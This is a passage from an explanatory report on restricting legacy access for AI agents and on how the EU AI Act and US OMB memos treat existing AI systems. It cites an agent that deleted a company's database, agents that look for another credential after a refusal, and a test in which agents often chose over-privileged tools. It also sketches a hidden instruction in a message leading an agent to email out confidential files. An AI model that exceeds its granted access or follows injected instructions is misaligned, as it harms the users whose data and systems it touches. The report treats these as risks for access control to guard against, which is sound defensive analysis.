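If a task runs once a year on average and the window is 90 days, λW is 90/365, or about 0.25, and the chance of missing the task is 78%. The next table gives the chance for other tasks and windows.

| Average use | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 37% | 5% | 0.3% | Almost 0 |
| Four times a year | 72% | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| Once a year | 92% | 78% | 61% | 37% |

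Even a full year of watching misses more than a third of the once-a-year tasks. To miss only 5%, the company would have to watch for about three years.

The formula fits tasks such as restoring a backup, which come up at unpredictable times. Closing the yearly accounts has a set date, so it will appear in a 90-day window only if the window includes that date. A company can therefore account for scheduled tasks by checking the calendar or asking the finance department. For emergencies, somebody has to list the permissions by hand or run a drill during the window.

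The agents at the invented company from earlier use 2,500 of their 10,000 permissions every week and need another 500 only occasionally. Suppose that each of the 500 is needed on average once a year, at random, and the company watches for 90 days. The control will record about 109 of them and miss 391. If the company restores each missed permission after its first failure, about 250 tasks, including some backup restorations, will fail in the first year of enforcement, or nearly five a week.

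These failures are easier to handle than the 2,500 that would happen in the first week if the company revoked everything. But they happen one at a time and months later, when the people who set up the control may no longer work on it. The agent may also respond to the refusal by looking for another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did.

### Improper access that somebody did use

Learning also approves access that the systems used but shouldn't have. Proper and improper uses both appear in the log as successful actions, so the control can't distinguish them. If PocketOS had been running a learning mode when it lost its database, the log would have included the deletion, and an automatic list generator would have proposed allowing it. The founder would have struck out that entry, but he would have been less likely to notice an agent reading a file it had no reason to open.

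A longer window makes this error more likely. An improper action that happens at an average rate λ has a 1 − e^(−λW) chance of occurring during a window of length W, and so getting onto the list. If it happens once a year on average, that chance is 22% for a 90-day window and 63% for a full year. The company can't choose a window that suits both purposes, because extending it to include a rare backup job also makes it more likely to include rare misuse.

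Requiring more than one use before approval doesn't solve the problem. If the control approves only permissions used at least twice in 90 days of logs, a once-a-year misuse has less than a 3% chance of getting onto the list, but so does a legitimate once-a-year task. The rule also approves misuse that happens every day, such as an agent copying customer data to the wrong place since it was first set up.

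Suppose the agents in the invented company use 350 of their 7,000 excess permissions during the window. The learned list then has 2,959 entries, of which about 12% are excess. That is far better than an import, which keeps all 7,000. The advantage is smaller when measured in permission-days, because all 10,000 permissions stay in force during the 90-day window and the 2,959 stay in force afterwards without review. The first-year total is about 1.7 million, compared with 3.65 million for accepting everything and 365,000 for a sunset date with steady reviewing.

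Those figures are a reason to combine the two. The company's reviewers could work during the 90 days of evidence collection, consulting the log of use as they go. At five minutes each, the 2,959 used permissions would take them about three weeks. They could spend the remaining time looking for emergency permissions among the unused ones.

### Why agents' use overstates what they need

An ordinary program opens a file because its code requires it, so the access it is observed using is a fairly good guide to the access it needs. But an agent often has several ways to do a task, and it may choose one that takes more access than necessary.

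Parkinson and colleagues cite a test that put 11 agents through 544 scenarios and counted how often each picked an over-privileged tool when one with less privilege would have sufficed. Six of the agents did so in more than 30% of cases and the other five less often, so the choice of model seems to matter. The result comes from test scenarios and doesn't measure the share of everyday tool calls that use too much access. But it's enough to undermine the assumption that an agent needs all the access it uses.

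Learning mode amplifies the habit, because a single use can put a permission on the list. Suppose an agent repeats the same task and independently picks the broader tool 30% of the time. After ten runs, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) that it has used the broader tool at least once. Even if it picks that tool only 5% of the time, the chance reaches 95% after 60 runs. Over a 90-day window, a task that runs daily will put nearly every tool the agent is at all inclined to use on the approved list.

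Parkinson and colleagues attribute the habit partly to tool interfaces, which rarely let the model compare how much authority each choice would require. A tool that edits any file in any repository may look as suitable for checking a line of text as a tool that reads one file. An employee might hesitate to use the administrator's login for a small job, but a model has no reason to hesitate unless its training or instructions supply one.

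What the log contains also depends on which tools the agent has. An agent with both a broad tool and a narrow one may use the broad one for tasks the narrow one could handle. The company could check by removing the broad tool in a test environment and seeing which tasks fail. This takes more work than reading logs, but it measures need more directly.

A list of individual permissions can also allow a dangerous combination. An agent might read messages from strangers on Monday, open confidential files on Tuesday and email a customer on Wednesday. Each action may be proper, so a learned list will allow all three, even in the same session. An instruction hidden in a stranger's message could then lead the agent to email out the confidential files. Parkinson and colleagues follow a published guideline called the "Agents Rule of Two", which forbids an agent to combine untrusted input, sensitive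 data and an outside channel in one session. Their version counts all the access an agent has had since the session began, because giving up access to a file doesn't make the agent forget its contents.

They also propose a more cautious way to learn from use. An agent would start with a small baseline and borrow extra permissions for a limited time, within limits set by its owner. Each loan would use up part of a budget, and the model would see how much before choosing. If the agent kept needing the same permission for legitimate work, the system would ask the owner whether to add it to the baseline, whereas ordinary learning mode would add it automatically. The proposal is still a design and leaves open how well it would work in practice.

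### Microsoft Entra's dynamic permissions

Microsoft, which makes the Entra system for managing identities and access, previewed a service for agents in November 2026. With this service, it is trying to avoid both importing and learning the approved list from existing access. At a conference that month, Microsoft (2026) warned customers that agents inherit unnecessary privileges and persistent access from identity systems that companies haven't cleaned up.

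Bradley (2026), in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, describes the intended design of the new service, called dynamic permissions. An agent starts with no authority, or the least it needs, and receives permissions for an approved task only while the task lasts. An agent that checks an expense claim, for instance, might be able to read the claim but not approve the payment. A company can also set policies that stop an agent from gaining authority its user doesn't have. Nair (2026), in *MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent Access*, adds that the permissions can shrink or end when the task changes.

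This design covers access that agents will get in the future. For agents that already have access, the service tries to detect excess permissions in connected business applications and help administrators remove them. Neither Bradley nor Nair explains how it decides that a permission is excessive. If it relies on recent use, it will make the errors described above. It may flag the permission to restore a backup but not flag a broad tool that an agent uses every day and doesn't need.

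Administrators can also write rules that forbid an agent from holding two particular roles together, such as creating invoices and approving payments. These rules can catch some combinations that a learned list would miss. But each rule covers only a pair of roles, so they can't express the Rule of Two exactly. To stop an agent from combining three things, an administrator would have to forbid two of them together, which also blocks some safe work.

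The preview covers only part of what an agent might reach. A company has to turn on detection for each existing catalogue, Entra's term for a collection of resources that it manages together. When Bradley tried the service in a test account, it didn't support many types of resource. Some applications returned "Unable to check", and one group of accounts returned "Not applicable". Bradley also points out that an empty list means only that the current view has no findings. If an agent had ten excess permissions in an unsupported application, the list would still be empty and the agent would keep all ten.

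## How the EU AI Act treats systems already on the market

When a law arrives after the technology it regulates, legislators have to decide whether existing systems may stay in use, much as a company decides what access its old systems keep. The European Union did this in Article 111 of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Under that article, most high-risk systems that reach the market before the rules for them apply can stay there without meeting those rules, as long as their design doesn't change significantly.

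Under the Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, which include hiring, education, law enforcement and border control. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on toys and medical devices. AI that is a safety component of such a product, or is such a product itself, is high-risk if the product needs an assessment by an outside body. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, and fewer fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

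The EU's legislators rewrote part of Article 111 in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* has the old and new wording side by side. The amended article has four paragraphs:

| Paragraph | What it covers | On the market or in use before | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
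| 1 | AI components of the EU's large IT systems | 2 August 2027 | Compliance by 31 December 2030 |
| 2 | High-risk systems for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 | Nothing until the design changes significantly |
| 2 | High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Nothing until the design changes significantly |
| 2 | Either kind, if intended for public authorities | The same two dates | Compliance by 2 August 2030 in any case |
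| 3 | General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Compliance by 2 August 2027 |
| 4 | Generators of synthetic audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Marking of their output by 2 December 2026 |

### Old systems with a deadline

Paragraph 1 covers AI components of databases that the EU runs for its member states, such as the Visa Information System. The amendment left the cut-off for these components at 2 August 2027, although the high-risk rules for Annex III uses now start four months later. A high-risk component that goes into service in October 2027 therefore misses the cut-off but predates those rules. It may fall under paragraph 2 instead, as a system for public authorities. It would then have to comply by August 2030, almost five months before the older components covered by paragraph 1.

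Since August 2026, providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text have had to mark the output as artificial. The amendment added paragraph 4, which gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start. The provider of an image generator launched on 3 August had to mark its output from the first day.

The law firm Hogan Lovells' article *The AI Act*, written before the amendment, pointed out that Article 111 didn't mention systems that have only transparency duties, such as chatbots. Lawyers could argue either that old chatbots were exempt or that they had to comply at once. The new paragraph's extra time for generators favours the second reading, because legislators wouldn't have needed to give old systems time to meet a rule that didn't bind them. But the Act still has no express provision for old chatbots.

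The bans in Article 5 have no exemption for existing systems. Eight of them have applied since February 2025, including those on social scoring and on inferring people's emotions at work or school. A company that had used emotion-recognition software on its staff since 2019 had to stop then, unless it had a medical or safety reason. The amendment added a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and this took effect on 2 December 2026. Some American rules also make existing systems comply or stop, and apply that requirement more widely.

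### General-purpose models that nobody can retrain

The EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, until 2 August 2027 to comply if their models were on the market before 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content among their duties. Providers of models that could pose risks across the whole EU market must also evaluate them, report incidents and keep the models secure.

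Most of these duties don't depend on how a model was trained, so a provider can evaluate or document an old model at any time. The copyright duty is harder to meet, because a provider can adopt a policy today but can't apply it to training that ended in 2023. The provider may also have lost the records it needs for the summary. The Commission has acknowledged that providers "may face various challenges" in meeting the 2027 date, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

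The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) don't require a provider to retrain an old model, or make it unlearn material, where that is impossible for work already done. A provider also doesn't have to recover information about training data if doing so would be a disproportionate burden. It must disclose and justify any such gap in its copyright policy and training summary. The summary is still due by 2 August 2027 (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*).

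The 2027 deadline applies to every old model. But for some of the steps that a new model's provider must take before training, an old model's provider must instead explain why it didn't take them. The guidelines aren't binding, and a court could be stricter.

The Act regulates a model separately from the systems built on it. A hiring system that uses a 2024 language model can therefore stay exempt after August 2027, even though the model's provider has to comply by then.

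### When the exemption for high-risk systems begins

Before the amendment, the cut-off for all high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. The cut-off is now the date when the high-risk rules start to apply. This moved it by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for Annex III uses, and by two years, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products.

Guidance and commentary from before July 2026 often gives the old cut-off date for the exemption. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, give the postponed starting dates for the rules but keep 2 August 2026 as the cut-off. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published* points out the mismatch. The final regulation, which prevails over the guidelines, moved the cut-off.

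The new wording ties the cut-off to "the date of application of Chapter III", but the chapter's sections don't all apply from the same date. The section on the bodies that certify systems has applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The legislators almost certainly meant the date for the sections with the high-risk requirements, since a cut-off in 2025 would have shortened the grace period they set out to clarify.

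Apart from the Article 5 bans, the Act applies to "operators" of these systems, including both providers and deployers, only after a significant change. An employer that starts using an exempt hiring system in 2029 therefore has none of the duties that the Act places on employers using a new one. Other laws still apply, including those on data protection and discrimination.

Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030, whether or not they change. The article is unclear about products that both ministries and private companies buy. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so a vendor that advertises to ministries probably has to make the product comply by that date. It is less clear whether a bank using the same product would also have to meet the deployer's duties by then.

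### How one early sale can exempt later ones

The number of systems covered by this exemption can grow, whereas an exemption for existing systems would normally cover fewer over time as old ones are replaced. Under recital 39 of the amending regulation (recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law), the exemption applies to a "type and model" of system. If the provider lawfully put at least one unit on the market or into service before the cut-off, it can keep selling other units of the same type and model afterwards, with no additional requirements or certification, as long as the design stays the same.

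If a vendor sells a hiring system to one employer on 1 December 2027, a day before the cut-off, and to 399 more over the next three years, all 400 can use it under the exemption. If each employer receives 5,000 applications a year, the exempt system screens 2 million a year, compared with 5,000 for the first employer alone. A competitor that launches a similar product on 3 December 2027 has to meet every requirement before its first sale.

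Under recital 39, the exemption also covers later customers. Microsoft's exemption for old app consents was narrower, because the next employee to connect the same app needed an administrator's approval.

EU product law usually treats each unit separately, so a new unit of an old model must meet the rules that apply on the day it goes on sale. The legislators described recital 39 as a clarification, but anyone who read Article 111 in the usual way will see it as an extension. A recital can help interpret an article but can't override it, so a court could still question how far recital 39 goes.

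The idea of a unit is also hard to apply to software. A manufacturer sells medical scanners as separate devices with a model number, but a hiring system may run as one copy on the vendor's servers, with a new version every week and different settings for each customer. Recital 39 doesn't specify whether a new customer account is another unit, or whether a version with 50 small updates is still the same model. It makes the exemption depend on an unchanged design, but the only change it names as ending the exemption is a "significant" one. The status of minor changes is therefore unclear, though they are probably allowed, since Article 111 itself mentions only significant changes.

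### What counts as a significant change

Under Article 111, systems lose the exemption if they undergo "significant changes in their designs", but the article does not define that phrase. A recital of the original Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 177*, describes a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines.

Under Article 3(23), a modification is substantial if it happens after the system has gone on the market or into service and meets one of two conditions:

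- The provider didn't foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment, and the change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements.
- The change alters the intended purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

A new high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. The assessment can cover planned changes in advance, such as a monthly update with new data.

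This definition works well for a system that has been through the assessment. An exempt hiring system has not, so it has no list of planned changes and no compliance for a change to affect. A regulator would instead have to judge whether the change would have affected compliance if the system had been subject to the requirements. Without an approved plan for updates, an exempt vendor might lose its exemption over a change that would be routine for a compliant competitor.

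Another difference is that recital 177 refers to changes in "design or intended purpose", while Article 111 mentions only design. The legislators could have changed this in 2026 but kept the narrower wording, and recital 39 also refers only to design. A vendor could argue that a new use for unchanged software isn't a significant change. A regulator could reply that the Act equates significant change with substantial modification, which includes a change of purpose.

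If a new purpose makes a system high-risk for the first time after the cut-off, the system probably never had the exemption, which is for high-risk systems that were on the market before then. For example, a company might start selling an existing general document summariser in 2028 as a tool for ranking job applicants.

The European Commission's draft guidelines cover only classification, and they restate Article 111 without defining a significant change. They acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected a final version by the end of 2026 (*Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, 2026). Article 96 of the Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and those would be a better place to define a significant change.

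### A CV-screening system that changes three times

In early 2027, a hypothetical vendor starts selling a system that scores job applications from 0 to 100. A recruiter looks at the scores and decides whom to interview. All the customers are private companies, so the 2030 deadline doesn't apply.

CV-sorting software is high-risk from the start, even when a recruiter is involved. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives it as an example, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports the Commission's view that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose or the area in which people use it.

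In 2028 the vendor redesigns the screen on which recruiters see the scores. If only the layout and colours change, recruiters see the same scores and can question them as easily as before, so the change is very unlikely to be significant. But a redesign can also affect human oversight, which is one of the high-risk requirements. If the new screen hides everyone who scores below 50, or fills in "reject" for them in advance, recruiters will probably overrule the system less often, and the vendor would have a weaker case for calling the change cosmetic.

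In 2029 the vendor replaces the language model that produces the scores. The same CV may now get 40 instead of 70, and the vendor can no longer rely much on any earlier test for bias against women or older applicants. The exemption should end with this change, because it affects accuracy and data requirements, and Hogan Lovells include algorithm choices among the things a significant change would affect.

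Smaller updates are harder to judge. The vendor may rent its model from another company, which adjusts it every few weeks under the same name. Under Article 111, significant changes to the system end the exemption no matter who makes them, so in principle the supplier could end the vendor's exemption without the vendor knowing. Twenty small updates could also change a model as much as replacing it would, but neither the article nor the recitals specify how to assess cumulative changes.

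In 2030 a customer lets the system reject applicants without asking a recruiter. This is probably the change that matters most to applicants, but it may require no new code. If the product has always had an automatic mode that was switched off, the customer only changes a setting, and the vendor can argue that the design is the same as in 2027.

The definition of substantial modification supports the opposite conclusion, that the system loses its exemption. Nobody now reviews a rejection before it goes out, so the change affects human oversight, and the system's purpose has arguably shifted from advising recruiters to deciding for them. This seems the better reading, at least if the vendor sold the system as an aid to recruiters. If the vendor's 2027 instructions already described automatic rejection as a normal use, the system could well keep its exemption.

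Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also become subject to the provider's obligations. An employer that changes the setting could therefore be responsible for a conformity assessment of software it didn't write. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. EU data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions about people, applies in any case.

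With this last change, the customer gives the system new technical permission to send a rejection, which may end the system's legal permission to operate without meeting the Act's requirements.

After a significant change, the provider must comply with the Act in full, including the conformity assessment. This makes replacing a model expensive, even if the new one is fairer. The provider may therefore keep the old model, much as exemptions in other industries have led companies to keep old equipment in use.

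### The dispute over the exemption

Critics object mainly to the lack of an end date. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, calling the provision "a loophole" and "a weak spot". Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, says that a hiring system, for example, may stay outside the Act indefinitely if it reaches the market before 2 December 2027, unless someone substantially alters it.

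Hogan Lovells made a similar point about the original text. The firm compared it with product safety law, which it said generally sets a later date by which non-compliant products must leave the market. It also contrasted high-risk systems with general-purpose models, for which an early launch only postpones the deadline. It doubted that avoiding disruption was a convincing reason for the difference, and wondered whether it gave existing products an unfair advantage.

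The missing date matters less if systems change often. Hogan Lovells thought rapid technical progress might force old systems to be replaced or redesigned, but that many serve a specific purpose and wouldn't need significant changes. If one exempt system in ten changes significantly each year, 73% are still exempt after three years (0.9³), compared with about 13% if half change each year. Nobody knows the real rate, partly because it depends on how regulators define a significant change. Hogan Lovells saw some hope in the term's vagueness, since it leaves room for a strict interpretation.

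Changes may also be hard to detect, a problem the critics don't raise. Like pinning, Article 111 relies on someone noticing them, but it doesn't require the provider of an exempt system to keep a copy or description of the design at the cut-off. A regulator who investigates a hiring system in 2031 may have nothing to compare it with except what the vendor chose to keep.

Lagodinsky also warns that the exemption gives companies an incentive to launch before the cut-off, especially with the riskiest systems, because those have the most obligations. Recital 39, adopted three months after his April 2026 article, strengthens that incentive because a single early sale can exempt hundreds of later ones. It is uncertain whether companies will rush, since a product launched too early may soon need a significant change, which would end the exemption, and some customers will prefer a system that has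 passed the assessment.

In 2021, when the Act was only a proposal, the EU's board of national data protection authorities (EDPB) and its data protection supervisor for EU institutions (EDPS) opposed exempting existing systems. They recalled this objection in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), which refers to Article 111(2) as a "grandfathering clause". They warned that a later cut-off would let more systems qualify, and asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency. They accepted that some reasons for the delay were at least partly objective.

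They also questioned a plan to tie the starting date to a Commission decision that standards and other support were ready. The legislators replaced that plan with fixed dates but didn't add an end date for private systems.

In Recital 177, the legislators give legal certainty, continuity of use and time for companies to adapt as their reasons. The amending regulation adds that the technical standards are late. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Without them, it has to work out for itself what counts as, for example, adequate accuracy in a hiring system, and risks being wrong.

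According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. It would be unreasonable to demand full compliance from every old system in the meantime. But the delay is a reason to start later, and legislators have already moved the start to December 2027 and August 2028. Once the standards exist, providers of old systems can use them as well as anyone else.

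Continuity is a better argument for some exemption. If every unassessed system had to stop on the same day, hospitals and employers could lose tools they depend on, and the outside bodies that carry out some of the assessments would face a long queue. But a deadline several years away would also prevent these problems, and the EU set such deadlines for public authorities, its own databases and general-purpose models.

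Legal certainty could support either exempting existing systems or setting a date by which they must comply. A vendor with an exempt system knows that no fixed date will force it to comply, which helps when it signs a five-year contract. But neither the vendor nor its customers can be sure which update will end the exemption, so a fixed date would be easier to plan for.

Recital 177 cites public accountability as the reason for the deadline on systems used by public authorities. A ministry's hiring system therefore has to comply by August 2030, but the Act may never protect people who apply to a private company that uses the same kind of software.

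## Rules that require existing AI systems to comply or stop

A government can give existing AI systems a deadline to meet the same requirements as new ones or go out of use, rather than exempting them, as Article 111 of the EU's AI Act does for most high-risk systems. The main example is the US federal government, where two successive administrations have applied such a rule to the AI that agencies use. The rule concerns legal permission to use a system, not the system's technical permissions.

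### The first deadline and its extensions

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set the first deadline in March 2024. Its memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, applied to "new and existing AI." Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum practices for any AI that affected people's rights or safety, and had to stop using any that didn't comply. One commenter doubted that OMB had the legal power to make agencies stop, but OMB (2024) replied that the AI in Government Act supported the requirement.

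Agencies count their AI by "use case", meaning one application of AI to one task. If a use case couldn't comply in time, the agency could ask OMB for up to one more year. The agency had to explain the delay, describe how it was limiting the risk in the meantime, and submit a plan for complying. OMB would not renew an extension.

By 16 December 2024, agencies had identified 227 uses that affected rights or safety, and OMB had granted extensions for 206 of them (91%), according to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. Later counts are higher, and the Brookings Institution's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the 2024 total at 351. If OMB granted no further extensions, the share with extensions was 59%.

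Another government summary, *AI in Action*, says OMB granted extensions "in select cases", which is hard to reconcile with either percentage. It also reports that agencies had finished impact assessments for more than 80% of the affected uses. If those are the same 227 uses, at least 160 of the extended uses already had an assessment and lacked something else. OMB also considered whether refusing an extension would interrupt critical services.

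The extensions would have run out by December 2025, but before then the Trump administration replaced the memo with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, which gave agencies a new deadline of 3 April 2026. A use with a full one-year extension therefore got another four months, although that extension was supposed to be final.

### What M-25-21 requires, and the ways out

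M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It exempts intelligence agencies and national security systems. For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

- Test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks.
- Complete an impact assessment, with a review by someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system.
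- Monitor it for poor performance and harm.
- Train the people who operate it.
- Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
- Give the people it affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
- Let users and the public submit feedback.

None of these practices requires an agency to list a system's technical permissions or remove excess ones, so an agency could follow all seven and leave an old system with every permission it had before. Agencies authorise their information systems through a separate process, which M-25-21 leaves in place.

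If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. M-25-21 has no extensions, but it offers three other ways to avoid some or all of the practices:

| Way out | Who decides | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver of one or more practices | The agency's chief AI officer, who can't delegate the decision | A written risk assessment showing that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations; a report to OMB within 30 days; yearly recertification |
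| Pilot | The chief AI officer | Limited scale and duration; a choice to opt out where possible; the minimum practices where practicable |
| Classification as not high-impact | An "appropriate agency official" | Written documentation to the chief AI officer if the use is on OMB's list of purposes presumed to be high-impact |

Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a presumed high-impact use isn't high-impact. The new memo made classification easier. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could make classification decisions, and needed a documented risk assessment of the particular system to do so.

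M-25-21 is stricter than Article 111 about later changes. Agencies must plan to reassess a system after a "significant modification", which includes a significant change in its purpose or context, even if its design stays the same.

### What happened in April 2026

Agencies had a lot left to do as the deadline approached. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in agencies' 2025 public AI inventories lacked some of the required information about risk.

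FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports a wide range of results, including these:

| Department or agency | Result |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance and said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
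| NASA | Reported compliance, but its one high-impact use still lacked an independent review and finished monitoring plans |
| State | Retired one pilot; its other two high-impact uses listed no appeal process |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use didn't yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot products |
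| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Didn't reply and hadn't published an updated inventory |

The deadline seems to have stopped few systems. The Labor Department didn't identify what it had paused, and some of the four AI uses at Veterans Affairs may only have returned to an earlier stage. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, said it hadn't had to terminate anything.

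The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) missed the deadline while using some of the government's most sensitive systems. OMB had approved five short extensions for the department under the first memo, FedScoop reported. In January 2026, DHS listed 51 active high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One was Mobile Fortify, an app that officers use to identify people by their faces or fingerprints. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used the app since May 2025 without finishing its impact assessment, monitoring plan, fail-safe or appeal process.

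A partial government shutdown had limited DHS's work for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings didn't accept this as an excuse, since agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

The department's July update filled in most of the missing risk information, as FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes, but also changed some labels. ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot" and deleted its risk information, although DHS stated that the tool had been operational since September 2025. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travellers without explanation and deleted the risk information it had already published.

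DHS also retired four AI uses, including ICE's Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond. A seven-year-old system that scores people is the kind that a deadline for existing AI should cover, but the deadline may not be why DHS retired it. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the tool hadn't helped as ICE intended.

### Classification decides how much gets reviewed

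Agencies made little use of waivers. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reviewed 20 compliance plans and found that most described a process for granting waivers, but no agency confirmed having approved one. The following April, FedScoop described a waiver in use at Los Alamos National Laboratory for a document-search tool, even though the Energy Department didn't classify the tool as high-impact.

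Relabelling a use as not high-impact is probably more attractive than getting a waiver because it takes less work. A waiver requires a risk assessment and yearly recertification, and it may remove only one of the seven required practices. Relabelling requires a written explanation, removes all seven, and has no expiry date.

Agencies did, however, remove the stricter status from some uses. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that had counted as affecting rights or safety, 175 became high-impact and 32 lost the stricter status. Eight other uses gained it. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

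The 2025 inventories contain 445 high-impact uses. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports another 110 that agencies presumed to be high-impact but decided were not. Wirtschafter calls the "principal basis" test extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, says it can be very hard to apply because AI often informs a human decision. She suggests it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process. The problem predates M-25-21, since the first memo also used the phrase. Just Security, a law and policy journal, criticised DHS for interpreting that memo narrowly.

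FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services classified only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact. None of the four uses it flagged a year earlier kept a stricter label. One of the four processed reports about the safety of children released from the department's care and recommended which reports staff should handle first. The closest match in the new inventory only extracts facts and checks that forms are complete, so the department considers it too limited to be a principal basis for decisions. That reason is fair if the tool no longer ranks the reports, but an extraction error could still delay help for a child, because the office receives hundreds of these forms a day and has too few people to review them.

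In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI for evaluating applicants generally isn't high-impact, although M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the purposes presumed to be high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the official's own review justifies the decision. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

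Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that an AI recommendation can strongly influence who gets a job. OPM's test also depends on what officials review. If a tool ranks 5,000 applicants and an official independently reviews the top 50, the tool has in effect rejected the other 4,950 by itself. The European Commission, by contrast, treats such software as high-risk even when a recruiter is involved.

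The Small Business Administration (SBA) had a more basic problem, which was that it had no process for identifying high-impact uses. Its inspector general reported this in September 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). In April, the SBA had been among the agencies that had identified no such uses. It was piloting a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans, which wasn't in its inventory. The inspector general considered the model high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed. The inspector general has the better case, since M-25-21 presumes that detecting fraud against government services is high-impact. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

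### Whether the deadline was worth having

Agencies have practical reasons for falling behind. Their compliance plans cite poor data, outdated infrastructure and a lack of staff with AI skills. Brookings found that the government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025, and that staff cuts may have removed recently hired experts. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. An agency without enough people to oversee a system can comply honestly only by stopping it or obtaining a waiver, but it can avoid both by relabelling the system.

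Even so, the deadline led agencies to do work that Article 111 doesn't require for exempt systems. Veterans Affairs documented its safeguards for 90 systems already in use, including tools that help doctors read breast exams. These entries give inspectors something to check, though they don't prove that the safeguards work. DHS also raised one airport-screening tool to high-impact, so reclassification can raise a system's category as well as lower it. Because the inventories are public, outsiders could notice the unexplained downgrades.

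Enforcement is the weak part. Agencies classify their own systems, and FedScoop mentions no penalty for those that missed the deadline. M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by a non-compliant system probably can't use the memo to make the agency stop. OMB could remove much of the incentive to relabel systems by requiring the same risk assessment and yearly renewal for a downgrade as for a waiver.

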